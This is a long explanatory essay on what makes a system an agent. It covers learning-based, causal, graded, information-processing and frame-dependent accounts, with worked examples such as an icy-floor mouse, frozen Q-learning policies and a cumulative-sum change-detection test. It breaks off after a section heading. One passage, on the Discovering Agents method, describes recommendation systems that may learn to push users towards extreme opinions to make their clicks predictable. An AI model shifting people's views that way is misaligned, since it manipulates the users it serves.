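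In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that a state can get its meaning without any learning. He describes a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state that means roughly "this is a quarter", and that state is mistaken if a worthless metal disc triggers it. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but a US quarter is now the wrong coin. According to Dennett, if the local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect balboas, its first acceptance of a balboa is correct, but if the machine got to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance has no meaning.

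Dretske could agree about the machine, since he thought that artefacts get their meaning only from the people who use them. Dennett claims, more radically, that people are in the same position. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect them. However cleverly the robot pursues its goals, they come from the sleeper's. In Dennett's view, human goals likewise come from natural selection, which built people to pass on genes. If he is right, people's thoughts get their meaning from the same process that gave the scarlet gilia its sense of the season.

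One answer to Dennett is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and wildflowers would be agents. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, and it assumes without argument that thermostats and wildflowers are not agents. Butlin also suggests borrowing Russell and Norvig's idea that an agent should have some independence from its designer's knowledge. Sober's comparison is a better defence, but it can also be disputed. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that selection over many generations affects which new variations can arise, and so helps explain why individuals have the complex traits they do. The admission rule in Sober's comparison doesn't affect which children are born in this way.

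Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence but grants it to Dretske in order to discuss something else. The theory Butlin goes on to develop therefore includes the requirement with little independent support.

### Learning what an output makes possible

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. During training, some pattern of activity in the image classifier AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training keeps the settings that make the pattern produce the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions just as the rat does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Having a function isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and nobody considers it an agent.

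Butlin's remedy is the instrumental view, on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs are selective responses to its inputs, and they result from a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

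Q-learning meets the second condition, but AlexNet does not. AlexNet would still fail it if its labels affected which picture came next, because its training algorithm only compares each label with the correct one.

The two conditions rule out planners, meaning systems that work out the best policy from a model a programmer gave them. The navigation system, for example, chooses a turn because of where it leads, but it hasn't learned, and Butlin says such systems have little autonomy. A robot programmed to run one particular maze efficiently fails the conditions for the same reason.

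They also rule out most systems that solve bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. Each of several levers pays out at random at its own rate, and the system has to find the best one. Butlin's reason for excluding these systems is that pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. This seems too quick. Suppose a player has two pulls left. One lever pays a coin with probability 0.6. The other is untested, and is equally likely to pay every time or never. For a single pull the tested lever is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. Over two pulls, the player can expect 1.2 coins from the tested lever, but starting with the untested one gives:

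$$0.5 \times (1 + 1) + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.6) = 1.3$$

So the player should start with the lever that would be the worse choice if there were only one pull, because the result will improve the next choice. This is instrumental behaviour, even though the levers never change. Butlin says only that bandit solvers are not "generally" agents, so a solver that learns and also explores in this way could still be an agent.

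Supervised copies best show why Butlin's two conditions have to work together. Engineers could record the moves that DQN, the Atari-playing system, makes on many screens, then train a second network to choose the same move for each screen. The copy might play just as well. Its outputs come from learning, and in a sense it makes them for their later effects, since those effects are why DQN made the same moves. But the copy's training treated the moves as correct labels and was not sensitive to their effects, so Butlin concludes that the copy is not an agent.

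A frozen policy raises the question of when a system has to be learning. If agents are things that can learn to act, a system is an agent before its training starts and stops being one when its developers freeze it. Butlin prefers to start from actions, understood as outputs that have the right kind of cause. On this approach an untrained system performs no actions, and it becomes an agent gradually as learning comes to explain more of what it does. It remains one after its developers freeze it, because its outputs still result from that learning. The chess program at its tournament is therefore an agent, and so is the frozen Q-learning system that goes on taking A and losing 10 every time. (A rival account, which defines agency by what a system would do if its actions had different effects, disagrees about such systems.)

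### Same behaviour, different pasts

If Butlin is right about DQN and its copy, two systems can respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is an agent, so no experiment on their present behaviour could show which one it is. This implication is hard to accept, but Butlin gives two reasons for accepting it.

The first reason is that theories based only on what happens at the moment of choice cannot easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet. Neither does much reasoning as it passes an array of pixels through a network to produce an answer, and the important difference is how the network got its settings. The second reason is that history can explain why a standard of success applies to a system. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning because hearts persisted in the population by pumping. Similarly, a move that loses points is a failure by DQN's own standard because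 its training favoured moves that led to more points.

But it isn't always clear what a system's history includes. Suppose engineers copy DQN's weights onto a second computer. That computer has never learned to play anything, yet it would be odd to deny that it is an agent if the first one is. Presumably it qualifies because its weights come from DQN's learning. But the supervised copy's weights also come from DQN's learning, though less directly, through the recorded moves. Butlin could reply that copying a file preserves the structure that instrumental learning produced, whereas supervised training builds a new one. If the new structure were identical to the old one, the two would differ only in how they were produced.

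Donald Davidson's 1987 swampman thought experiment is the extreme case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a living man. The duplicate greets the man's friends and moves into his house. It has the man's dispositions but no past, and on some theories of mental content it therefore has no thoughts. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, these theories require that the structures behind meaningful states persist because of a process that gave them a function, such as natural selection.

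Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion that swampman would not immediately be an agent. "Immediately" suggests that he could become one by learning, but even this is uncertain on a strict reading, because Butlin's second condition requires the learning process itself to have a function. Butlin says that in all real cases learning gets its function from natural selection or from a designer, and neither produced swampman's brain.

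Most people would say that swampman acts when he picks up an umbrella because it is raining. Those who think an agent must have the right history can answer that nobody should give up a good theory over a creature that will never exist. That seems fair for swampman, but it doesn't help with supervised copies, which engineers can easily make. Theories that require learning aren't the only ones with this problem, since Dennett also takes a thing's past to determine what its states mean, as with the drinks machine that reached Panama by mistake.

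### Owning the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the learning requirement without relying on a theory of meaning. Räz argues that agents must control what they do, and that this means owning the mechanism that produces their behaviour. A system comes to own its mechanism by learning from interacting with the world. Räz accepts that people are therefore not agents at birth.

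The main example is projective simulation, a learning program that the physicist Hans Briegel introduced in 2012. Its memory is a network of remembered situations and actions. An input starts a random walk through the network, which ends in an action, and a reward makes the steps that led there more likely next time. In one simple game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program doesn't know what the arrows mean. Each link from an arrow to a move has a weight of 1, so the program moves at random. If it forgets nothing, every successful move adds 1 to the weight of the link it used. After eight successful moves to the right in response to a right arrow, the probability of making that move again is:

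$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{right arrow}) = \frac{1+8}{(1+8)+1} = 0.9$$

Räz holds that the earliest moves are not actions, because they resulted from chance and from probabilities the designers set, but that the later moves are rudimentary actions, because the program's own successes produced the 0.9 probability. A program hard-wired to follow the arrows would block every attack from the start, but Räz does not count it as an agent.

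Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A stochastic process model for free agency under indeterminism*, use the same program to answer a worry about free will. If chance determines which action someone takes, the action may seem to be nobody's doing. They argue that a process of deliberation with chance built in can still be free agency, a capacity they ascribe to many animals. According to Räz, they count the program as an agent because its behaviour comes from a memory rooted in its own learning history. Räz calls this a thin notion of agency, since the program represents no reasons or intentions.

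The program falls short of Butlin's standard in one respect if the attacker's next arrow doesn't depend on the program's last move. It then only has to learn the best response to each arrow, much as AlexNet learns the right label for each picture. For a maze with a reward only at the end, researchers added a mechanism that divides the reward among the program's recent moves, giving the most to the latest. That version would meet Butlin's standard because it learns moves that lead to later rewards.

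The idea of owning a mechanism is also hard to apply. Räz considers a program with the fixed rule "repeat a move if it was rewarded, otherwise switch". It would cope if the arrows reversed their meaning, but Räz does not call it an agent because its designers settled in advance how it would respond to every history. Räz concedes that the designers of projective simulation also fixed the rule for changing the weights. Given a history, that rule determines the probability of each move. The difference between the two programs looks like one of degree, but Räz needs it to separate a candidate agent from something that is not an agent at all.

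Räz adds that learning becomes necessary in practice when environments are complicated. A program that stored the best path for every maze would soon need an impossible amount of memory. If each of the 54 squares in a six-by-nine maze can be open or blocked, there are 2<sup>54</sup> layouts, or about 18 quadrillion. But a planner with a map of the current maze can calculate the best path without learning or storing paths for other mazes.

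### Models and reasons

Projective simulation and Q-learning can work without representing reasons, but some artificial systems come closer to the standard philosophical picture of action. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those that search forward through a model of the environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

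The choice between actions A and B shows why this is attractive. In the model-based system, the record that A leads to C resembles a belief about what an action will do, and the record that C brings a reward of 10 functions partly as a desire. Together, these records make sense of the choice and cause it, as Davidson required. The Q-learning system has no such records.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent of any kind by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. The navigation system arguably makes such models whenever it compares two routes, although it has never learned, while a Q-learning system does not make them. On the instrumental view, only the Q-learning system is an agent.

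### Action without any learning

All of these accounts require an outcome-sensitive process or a model to produce agency. Tyler Burge, in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), started instead from the behaviour of simple organisms. A paramecium, a single-celled creature found in ponds, swims by beating its tiny surface hairs in coordination. Burge counts this swimming as action because it serves the organism's needs and the organism as a whole does it, through what he calls its central behavioural capacities. The paramecium doesn't need to have beliefs or to have learned to swim for its swimming to count as action.

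In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a spider walks across the floor, and then a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern. The spider acts only in the first case, and people can tell this without knowing whether it learned to walk.

Other philosophers also think human beings are the wrong place to begin. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from intentional human action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* proposes treating simple systems governed by goals and feedback, such as insects, as the standard examples of agents. People would then be agents only by extension, as countries and companies are.

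Burge's view also weakens one of the motives for requiring learning, because it can exclude the scarlet gilia's colour change without mentioning learning. The change happens in the plant's flowers and is not a coordinated movement by the whole plant. It is less clear what makes a capacity "central". In an animal with a brain, the brain is the natural place to look. A paramecium has no nervous system. When it bumps into something, calcium flows in through its outer membrane and makes its hairs reverse their beat, so it backs away. Nothing in the cell corresponds very well to a centre of control. Without a better account of "central", it is hard to decide whether a young sunflower acts when it turns to follow the sun.

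Even so, newly hatched animals give Burge a strong case against the learning requirement. A sea turtle hatchling digs itself out of the sand and crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. On Butlin and Räz's view, this first crawl can't be an action if the turtle hasn't learned any part of it, yet it looks as much like an action as anything the turtle does later.

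The crawl even fits half of Butlin's theory. It brings the turtle nothing until it reaches the water, and turtles crawl this way because their ancestors' crawling led to the sea. Natural selection was sensitive to that later effect roughly as Monte Carlo control is, since it "scores" whole lives as Monte Carlo control scores whole episodes. Butlin writes at one point that having a goal requires a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind", which seems to allow selection to take the place of learning. If it can, the hatchling is acting and Dennett's objection succeeds. But the gilia's white flowers also bring no benefit until the moths arrive, so anyone who accepts selection in place of learning will need something like Burge's appeal to the whole organism to deny that the flower is acting too.

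## Whether an agent must adapt when its actions have new effects

Butlin and Räz look at a system's past to decide whether it is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat responding to a colder room is not adapting in this sense, because it is following the same policy as before.

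Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that reasons move agents to act. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would set a different price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that blocks a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a different formal test in 2018, which counts a system as an agent if treating it as pursuing an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues point out that this test considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent because the rock happens to block the pipe perfectly. The test also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of that behaviour is already too short to compress.

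### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. There is cheese in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise in the left. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it gets there and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left:

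$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1, choosing right gives 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

The experimenter could change the ice instead. If $p$ falls to 0.25 while $q$ stays at 0.9, choosing right gives only 0.30, and an informed mouse should set off to the left to slip to the right. Some changes, though, would not show whether the mouse adapts. If $p$ is unchanged and $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, right is still the better choice, at 0.55, so a mouse would have reason to keep going right even if it had adapted.

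An ordinary causal model of this scene has three variables, each of which affects the next: the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are $p$ for position, $q$ for utility and the mouse's policy for its choice. Researchers often assume that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent of one another. Moving the cheese, for example, doesn't make the ice more slippery. An agent violates this assumption because its policy depends on $p$ and $q$.

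Whether a failure to adapt counts against agency depends on when the experimenter intervenes. A pre-policy intervention comes before the mouse settles on a policy, so the mouse can take it into account. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, when it is too late to adapt. Suppose the mouse repeats the task many times and can learn only from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese for every round, and measuring the mouse's choices once they have settled, is a pre-policy intervention. Moving it for one round after that is a post-policy intervention. The mouse will go the wrong way in that round, but this is no evidence against its being an agent, since a driver would also press the wrong pedal if a mechanic had secretly swapped them.

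### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

So far the example has assumed that the mouse makes a decision and that cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues also give algorithms that work this out from experiments:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, including the mechanism variables. Vary one of the two and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Whenever the mechanism of one variable, V, responds to the mechanism of another, W, remove all of W's effects on other things. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake.
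3. Remove all of V's effects instead. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was responding because of what V brings about.
4. If V and W pass both tests, label V a decision and W a goal of that decision.

The mouse's policy responds to $q$. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so step 2 removes nothing. In step 3, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice, and the policy stops responding to $q$. The choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its goal. The policy also responds to $p$, but not if the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse is. The mouse's position is therefore only a means to the cheese.

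Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents choose the best policy after every change, which real mice do not always do. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the procedure tests for. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure will find the agents in a system where nothing else responds this way, but not that everything that responds this way is an agent. The procedure also wrongly counts a robot and the person it helps as one agent if they have exactly the same goal.

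The method can help find out what a system is trying to influence. Recommendation systems may learn to push people towards extreme opinions because this makes their clicks more predictable. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues object that developers usually build such models from past clicks. If recommendations began to change people's opinions in a new way, the clicks would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system would still be adapting to its influence on people.

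### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would operate the same way if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooling unit. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. Likewise, they say that a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once training is over, because it will not adapt, but that the training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

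Butlin's historical view counts systems with frozen policies as agents, including the Q-learning system that keeps taking action A and losing 10 every time. Under the causal definition, that system isn't an agent, because the results of A will never change what it does.

Part of this disagreement is about whether the agent includes the training process. Both sides trace the policy's apparent purpose to its training, but Butlin treats training as the policy's history, while Kenton and colleagues treat it as part of the agent. They still disagree about whether the frozen policy is an agent on its own, and each view has an awkward consequence.

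The causal definition avoids the problem of systems that behave identically but have different pasts. If engineers freeze DQN, the Atari-playing system, neither it nor its supervised copy will adapt, so neither is an agent. Swampman has no past, but he is an agent as soon as he exists, because he will leave his umbrella at home if someone tells him that it leaks.

But the definition also excludes the chess program, which gives up a rook to win ten moves later. If tournament organisers announced that pawns could now capture straight ahead, a human player would adjust before the first move, but the program would play as before. A defender of the historical view can say that the program is still an agent, though a narrowly specialised one. This seems right for the chess program but less convincing for the Q-learning system, whose choice of A no longer achieves anything that its training rewarded.

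Classifying a thermostat together with its designers as an agent is less informative than it looks, because the designers are already agents and do all the adapting. By the same reasoning, a hammer together with its manufacturer is an agent, since the manufacturer would make different hammers if nails were different. The training process is a better example because it adapts without anyone redesigning it.

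### Who tells the system about the change

Kenton and colleagues assume that the system is aware of the change. People can learn of it from someone else, and the mouse can learn of it through repeated trials. A system can therefore meet their causal definition by adapting to changes, even if it cannot detect them. A car's navigation system cannot discover that a bridge has closed, but it will find another route once someone updates its map. It is therefore an agent on that definition, though not on Butlin's. The same assumption appears in theorems about agents that do well across many environments. In the version in *Math for AI safety* (2026), the agent always knows which intervention is in force.

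*Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1960s, distinguishes two kinds of adaptation in control systems. In open-loop adaptation, a controller identifies the conditions and selects a policy to match. In closed-loop adaptation, it measures how well its policies have performed and uses the results to select the next one. Open-loop adaptation copes quickly with changes that the designer expected, but it cannot correct a wrong match. The article gives the example of a reversed input signal. A simple servo, a device that corrects errors in position, starts to push the wrong way and swings back and forth, whereas a person tracking a moving target reverses their own movements in less than half a second.

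For some systems, it is hard to say what being aware of a change in their actions' effects would mean. A newly hatched turtle crawls toward the brightest part of the horizon, which normally leads it to the sea but leads it inland when the brightest light comes from a hotel. Nobody can tell the turtle about the change, and it doesn't get repeated trials in which to discover it. Its failure to adapt could mean that it has no goal, or only that it cannot learn of the change, and the causal definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

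The opposite problem arises when informing a system is too easy. Suppose a manufacturer adds a switch that reverses a thermostat's rule, for use with cooling units. Whoever installs a cooling unit flips the switch, and the thermostat then works correctly. It would be odd if adding a switch had made the thermostat an agent. Its policy could be described as unchanged, because it was always "follow the rule that the switch selects", but an informed person's policy could be described the same way, as always having been "do what seems best given what people have told me".

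A better answer is that the switch covers only one change. The theorem in *Discovering Agents* assumes that the experimenter can impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes, and that the agent responds well to each one. No real system can respond well to every such relation, but people come much closer than a thermostat with two settings, so adaptation looks like a matter of degree.

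### Degrees of functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the causal definition into a graded one in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They say a system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes (an outcome model), and adapt its behaviour to maintain its performance when the outcome model changes. The objective may come from someone else.

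Each ability has three levels. Actions can depend on the current input alone, on a stored summary of the situation, or on flexible knowledge and beliefs. An outcome model can contain correlations, predictions of an action's effects, or conclusions about what would have happened had an earlier action been different. Adaptation can be contextual (the system adjusts to its current situation), parametric (it changes the settings of its policy) or reflective (it reconsiders how it learns).

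A thermostat has no outcome model and doesn't adapt, so it has no functional agency. A self-driving car predicts the effects of steering and braking, and adapts to conditions such as the state of the road. A robotic gripper can adjust its policy's settings after successes and failures, such as when a finger becomes less responsive. People can change their whole strategy, for example from trial and error to working from rules. Miehling and colleagues also credit language models with contextual adaptation, although the models' weights don't change in use.

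These levels are useful for describing systems, but it isn't clear that they rank agency. A car that handles a hundred new conditions from context seems to adapt better than a gripper that relearns one grasp, yet the gripper's kind of adaptation ranks higher. Requiring an outcome model may also add little. If correlations are enough for an outcome model, the Q-learning system's stored values probably qualify, and then nearly everything that adapts has one. The system also has to respond to changes in its outcome model, but the model may not change when the world does. A navigation system with a ten-year-old map meets this condition as long as it would respond to a new map.

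### Systems that change their own rule

The causal definition depends on how a system behaves in experiments. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because a good poker player can lose through bad luck and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They classify systems by how they process information instead. In their equations, $I$ is the input, $R$ is the response and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

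A Class I system has no memory. It passes its input on, larger or smaller by a factor $\alpha$ that does not depend on the input:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

A Class II system applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$, which may involve memory but never changes:

$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

In a Class III system the transformation itself changes after each response, according to an updating rule $\mathcal{G}$:

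$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They simulated one system of each class. The Class I system was a "thermostatic switch" that alternated between two values of $\alpha$. The Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The Class III system was a memristor that also slowly adjusted the strength and baseline of its input to keep its internal activity near a target.

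They compared the systems in three ways. When they plotted output against a regularly repeating input, the switch produced two fixed lines, the memristor a loop that retraced itself, and the adaptive memristor a loop that drifted. They then measured how long the output took to change sign after the input did. This lag was zero for the switch, small and constant for the memristor, and steadily growing for the adaptive memristor. Finally, they raised the frequency of the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated how strongly the output $y$ followed the input $u$ in overlapping windows of four seconds:

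$$y(t) \approx m(t)\,u(t) + b(t)$$

The gain $m$ stayed constant for the switch and settled to a constant for the memristor, but it rose clearly for the adaptive memristor after 30 to 40 seconds. The baseline $b$ drifted too.

The rising gain is the weakest of these results. An ordinary low-pass filter, which Kagan and colleagues place in Class II, lets slow signals through and smooths out fast ones. For a filter with a time constant $\tau$ of 0.1 seconds, the gain at frequency $f$ would be:

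$$m = \frac{1}{1 + (2\pi f \tau)^2}$$

This falls from about 0.996 at 0.1 cycles per second to about 0.025 at 10, although the filter's rule never changes. The drifting loop and growing lag are better evidence, because the input repeated at a constant rate.

The classes are also hard to apply to the thermostat. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in Class II. A thermostat with separate "on" and "off" temperatures belongs in Class II, because between those temperatures its output depends on whether the heating was already on. Their simulated switch isn't much like a thermostat, since it switches at regular intervals regardless of its input.

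A system can change its own rule without responding to the effects of its actions. The adaptive memristor adjusts to its own internal activity, and would adjust in the same way if its output were connected to a heater, a cooler or nothing at all. It therefore belongs to Class III but is not an agent under the causal definition. The equation for Class III systems allows this because $\mathcal{G}$ depends on the system's response, not on the effects of that response.

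The table applies all four accounts to systems from the earlier examples.

| System | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues | Miehling and colleagues | Kagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Cannot be an agent |
| Frozen Q-learning system | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Cannot be an agent |
| Q-learning system that is still learning | Agent | Agent | Agent, if its stored values are an outcome model | May be an agent |
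| Navigation system with a manufacturer's map | Not an agent | Agent, if someone updates the map | Agent, if someone updates the map | Depends on whether a new map changes its rule or only its input |

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

The uncertain entry for the navigation system reflects a general problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgement about a system's agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, which they call a reference frame.

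*Defining Agency* (2009), an influential paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions for agency. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual. It must be a source of activity, meaning that it modulates its own interaction with the environment. And it must regulate that interaction according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. A person with a Parkinson's tremor meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the tremor follows no norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second, because the mother brings about the warming, even though the result is good by the kitten's norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. So, presumably, does a gliding bird, because it exploits the wind through small wing movements, even though the wind supplies most of the energy.

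Abel and colleagues treat adaptivity as a separate fourth condition and argue that each of the four depends on a frame:

- The boundary of an individual can be drawn in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.
- What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
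- Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- Every system adapts to something. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh made this point in 1963 and concluded that the useful question is what a system adapts to. A frozen policy adapts constantly if any change in output is adaptation, and never adapts if only a new response to the same input counts.

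Kenton and colleagues accept the point about variables and illustrate it with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the accuracy of the thermometer's readings. If a model includes all three, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision with accuracy as its goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision instead. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward.

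*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection, that the procedure finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that needs only an ordinary causal model. This removes the arbitrary choice of whether to include mechanism variables, but someone still has to choose the other variables.

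### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues reply to Abel and colleagues that if agency depended on the observer's frame, it would be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Their own hierarchy also seems to depend on a frame. The adaptive memristor changes its rule only if the strength and baseline of its input are part of the rule. If they were treated as part of its memory, like the internal state of the ordinary memristor, the device would belong to Class II, because the equations that govern the whole device never change.

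But a judgement can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A train has one speed relative to the track and another relative to a second train, but each speed has one correct value, whether or not anyone measures it. *Adaptive Control Theory* treats adaptation the same way. It defines "adaptive" as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and its purpose, so every controller is adaptive in some sense. Once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined tests to determine how adaptive a controller is. According to the article, many early disputes arose because each engineer thought his own classification was the obvious one.

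One of these tests uses two tasks that no single policy can do both of well. The mouse could face many rounds with the cheese usually on the right, then many with it usually on the left, without any sign of which period it is in. "Always go right" succeeds in 70% of rounds in the first period and 30% in the second. If the mouse ends up succeeding in 70% of rounds in both, it must have changed how it chooses. Even if we describe its behavior as one fixed rule that takes its whole history as input, the mouse still did something that the frozen policy cannot do.

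Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame itself arbitrary. This is harder to accept, because a frame that counts every change of output as adaptation makes everything adaptive and is useless for telling systems apart. Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables, such as that it must be clear how to measure and intervene on each one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

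Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the observer's role. They argue that if a system is an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must define its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane. The regress isn't convincing if facts relative to a frame hold without anyone adopting that frame. Their point about norms is stronger, because a bacterium that fails to find food dies whatever goal an observer ascribes to it, whereas the broken thermostat loses nothing at any temperature. Their conditions set a high standard for machines but do not exclude them in principle because, as Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the conditions do not mention being alive.

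For a frozen policy, the purpose of the question often determines what to count as part of the system. Suppose a firm wants to leave a frozen trading program running overnight. The developers will be asleep, so the relevant system is the program without them, and it will not adapt if its trades begin to move prices in a new way. If the firm wants to know why the program trades as it does, the system includes the training process, because a change in the effects of trading during training would have produced a different program.

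## How a system detects that its environment has changed

To adapt overnight, a trading program would first have to detect that its trades had begun to move prices differently. One losing trade would not be enough to show this, because good strategies also lose money sometimes.

Suppose a system has pressed a lever many times, and the lever has given a reward at random on 80% of presses. Then a press gives nothing. This could be chance, since one press in five fails even when nothing has changed. It could also be the first result of a new regime, a period in which the environment follows different rules, such as a reward on only 20% of presses. If the system reacts to every failure, it will keep abandoning a good lever, but if it waits until it is certain of a change, it will keep pressing after rewards have become rare.

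A system can sometimes check an unexpected observation by looking again. Raja, Leshchenko and Kim, in *Leveraging Conflict to Bridge Cognitive Reasoning and Generative Algorithms*, argue that autonomous agents need to be able to identify unexpected conditions and adapt to them. In their proposal, an agent that sees what seems to be a meat dish on the table during dessert looks again from a slightly different angle. If the dish is still there, the agent starts to reason about why. This would catch mistakes of perception, but it wouldn't help with the lever, because the food tray would still be empty. The system would have to press the lever more times to find out whether the payoff has changed.

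### Page's cumulative-sum test

In "Continuous Inspection Schemes" (1954), the statistician E. S. Page described a test that keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. After each result $x_t$, the score $S_t$ is:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{new regime})}{P(x_t \mid \text{old regime})}\right)$$

With the lever, a failure has probability 0.8 in the new regime and 0.2 in the old one, so each failure adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to the score and each success subtracts the same amount. The score never drops below 0. Without that floor, a long good period would push the score far down, and it would take an equally long bad period to bring it back up.

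Since every step has the same size, the system only has to count net failures, and it raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. To find out how long this takes, let $f$ be the probability of a failure and $d_i$ the average number of presses that the count needs to get from $i$ to $i+1$. At 0, each press either raises the count or leaves it where it is, so $d_0 = 1/f$. At any higher count, a success lowers the count by one, and it then has to climb back before it can go further:

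$$d_i = 1 + (1-f)(d_{i-1} + d_i), \quad \text{so} \quad d_i = \frac{1 + (1-f)\,d_{i-1}}{f}$$

| Net failures | Average presses before the change ($f = 0.2$) | Average presses after the change ($f = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 25 | 1.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 105 | 1.64 |
| 3 to 4 | 425 | 1.66 |
| **0 to 3** | **135** | **4.5** |
| **0 to 4** | **560** | **6.1** |

An alarm at three net failures therefore comes about 4.5 presses after the change, or slightly sooner if the count is above 0 when the lever changes. False alarms come every 135 presses on average. With the threshold at four, the alarm takes about 6.1 presses and false alarms come every 560. Raising the threshold from three to four thus adds less than two presses of delay and makes false alarms about four times as rare. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the system loses from a bad press and from leaving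 a good lever.

The test works this well because the system has both payoff rates in advance. If the lever's payoff rate fell to 50% instead of 20%, the alarm at three would take 12 presses on average to go off. If the rate rose to 100%, the alarm would never go off.

### Estimating when the last change happened

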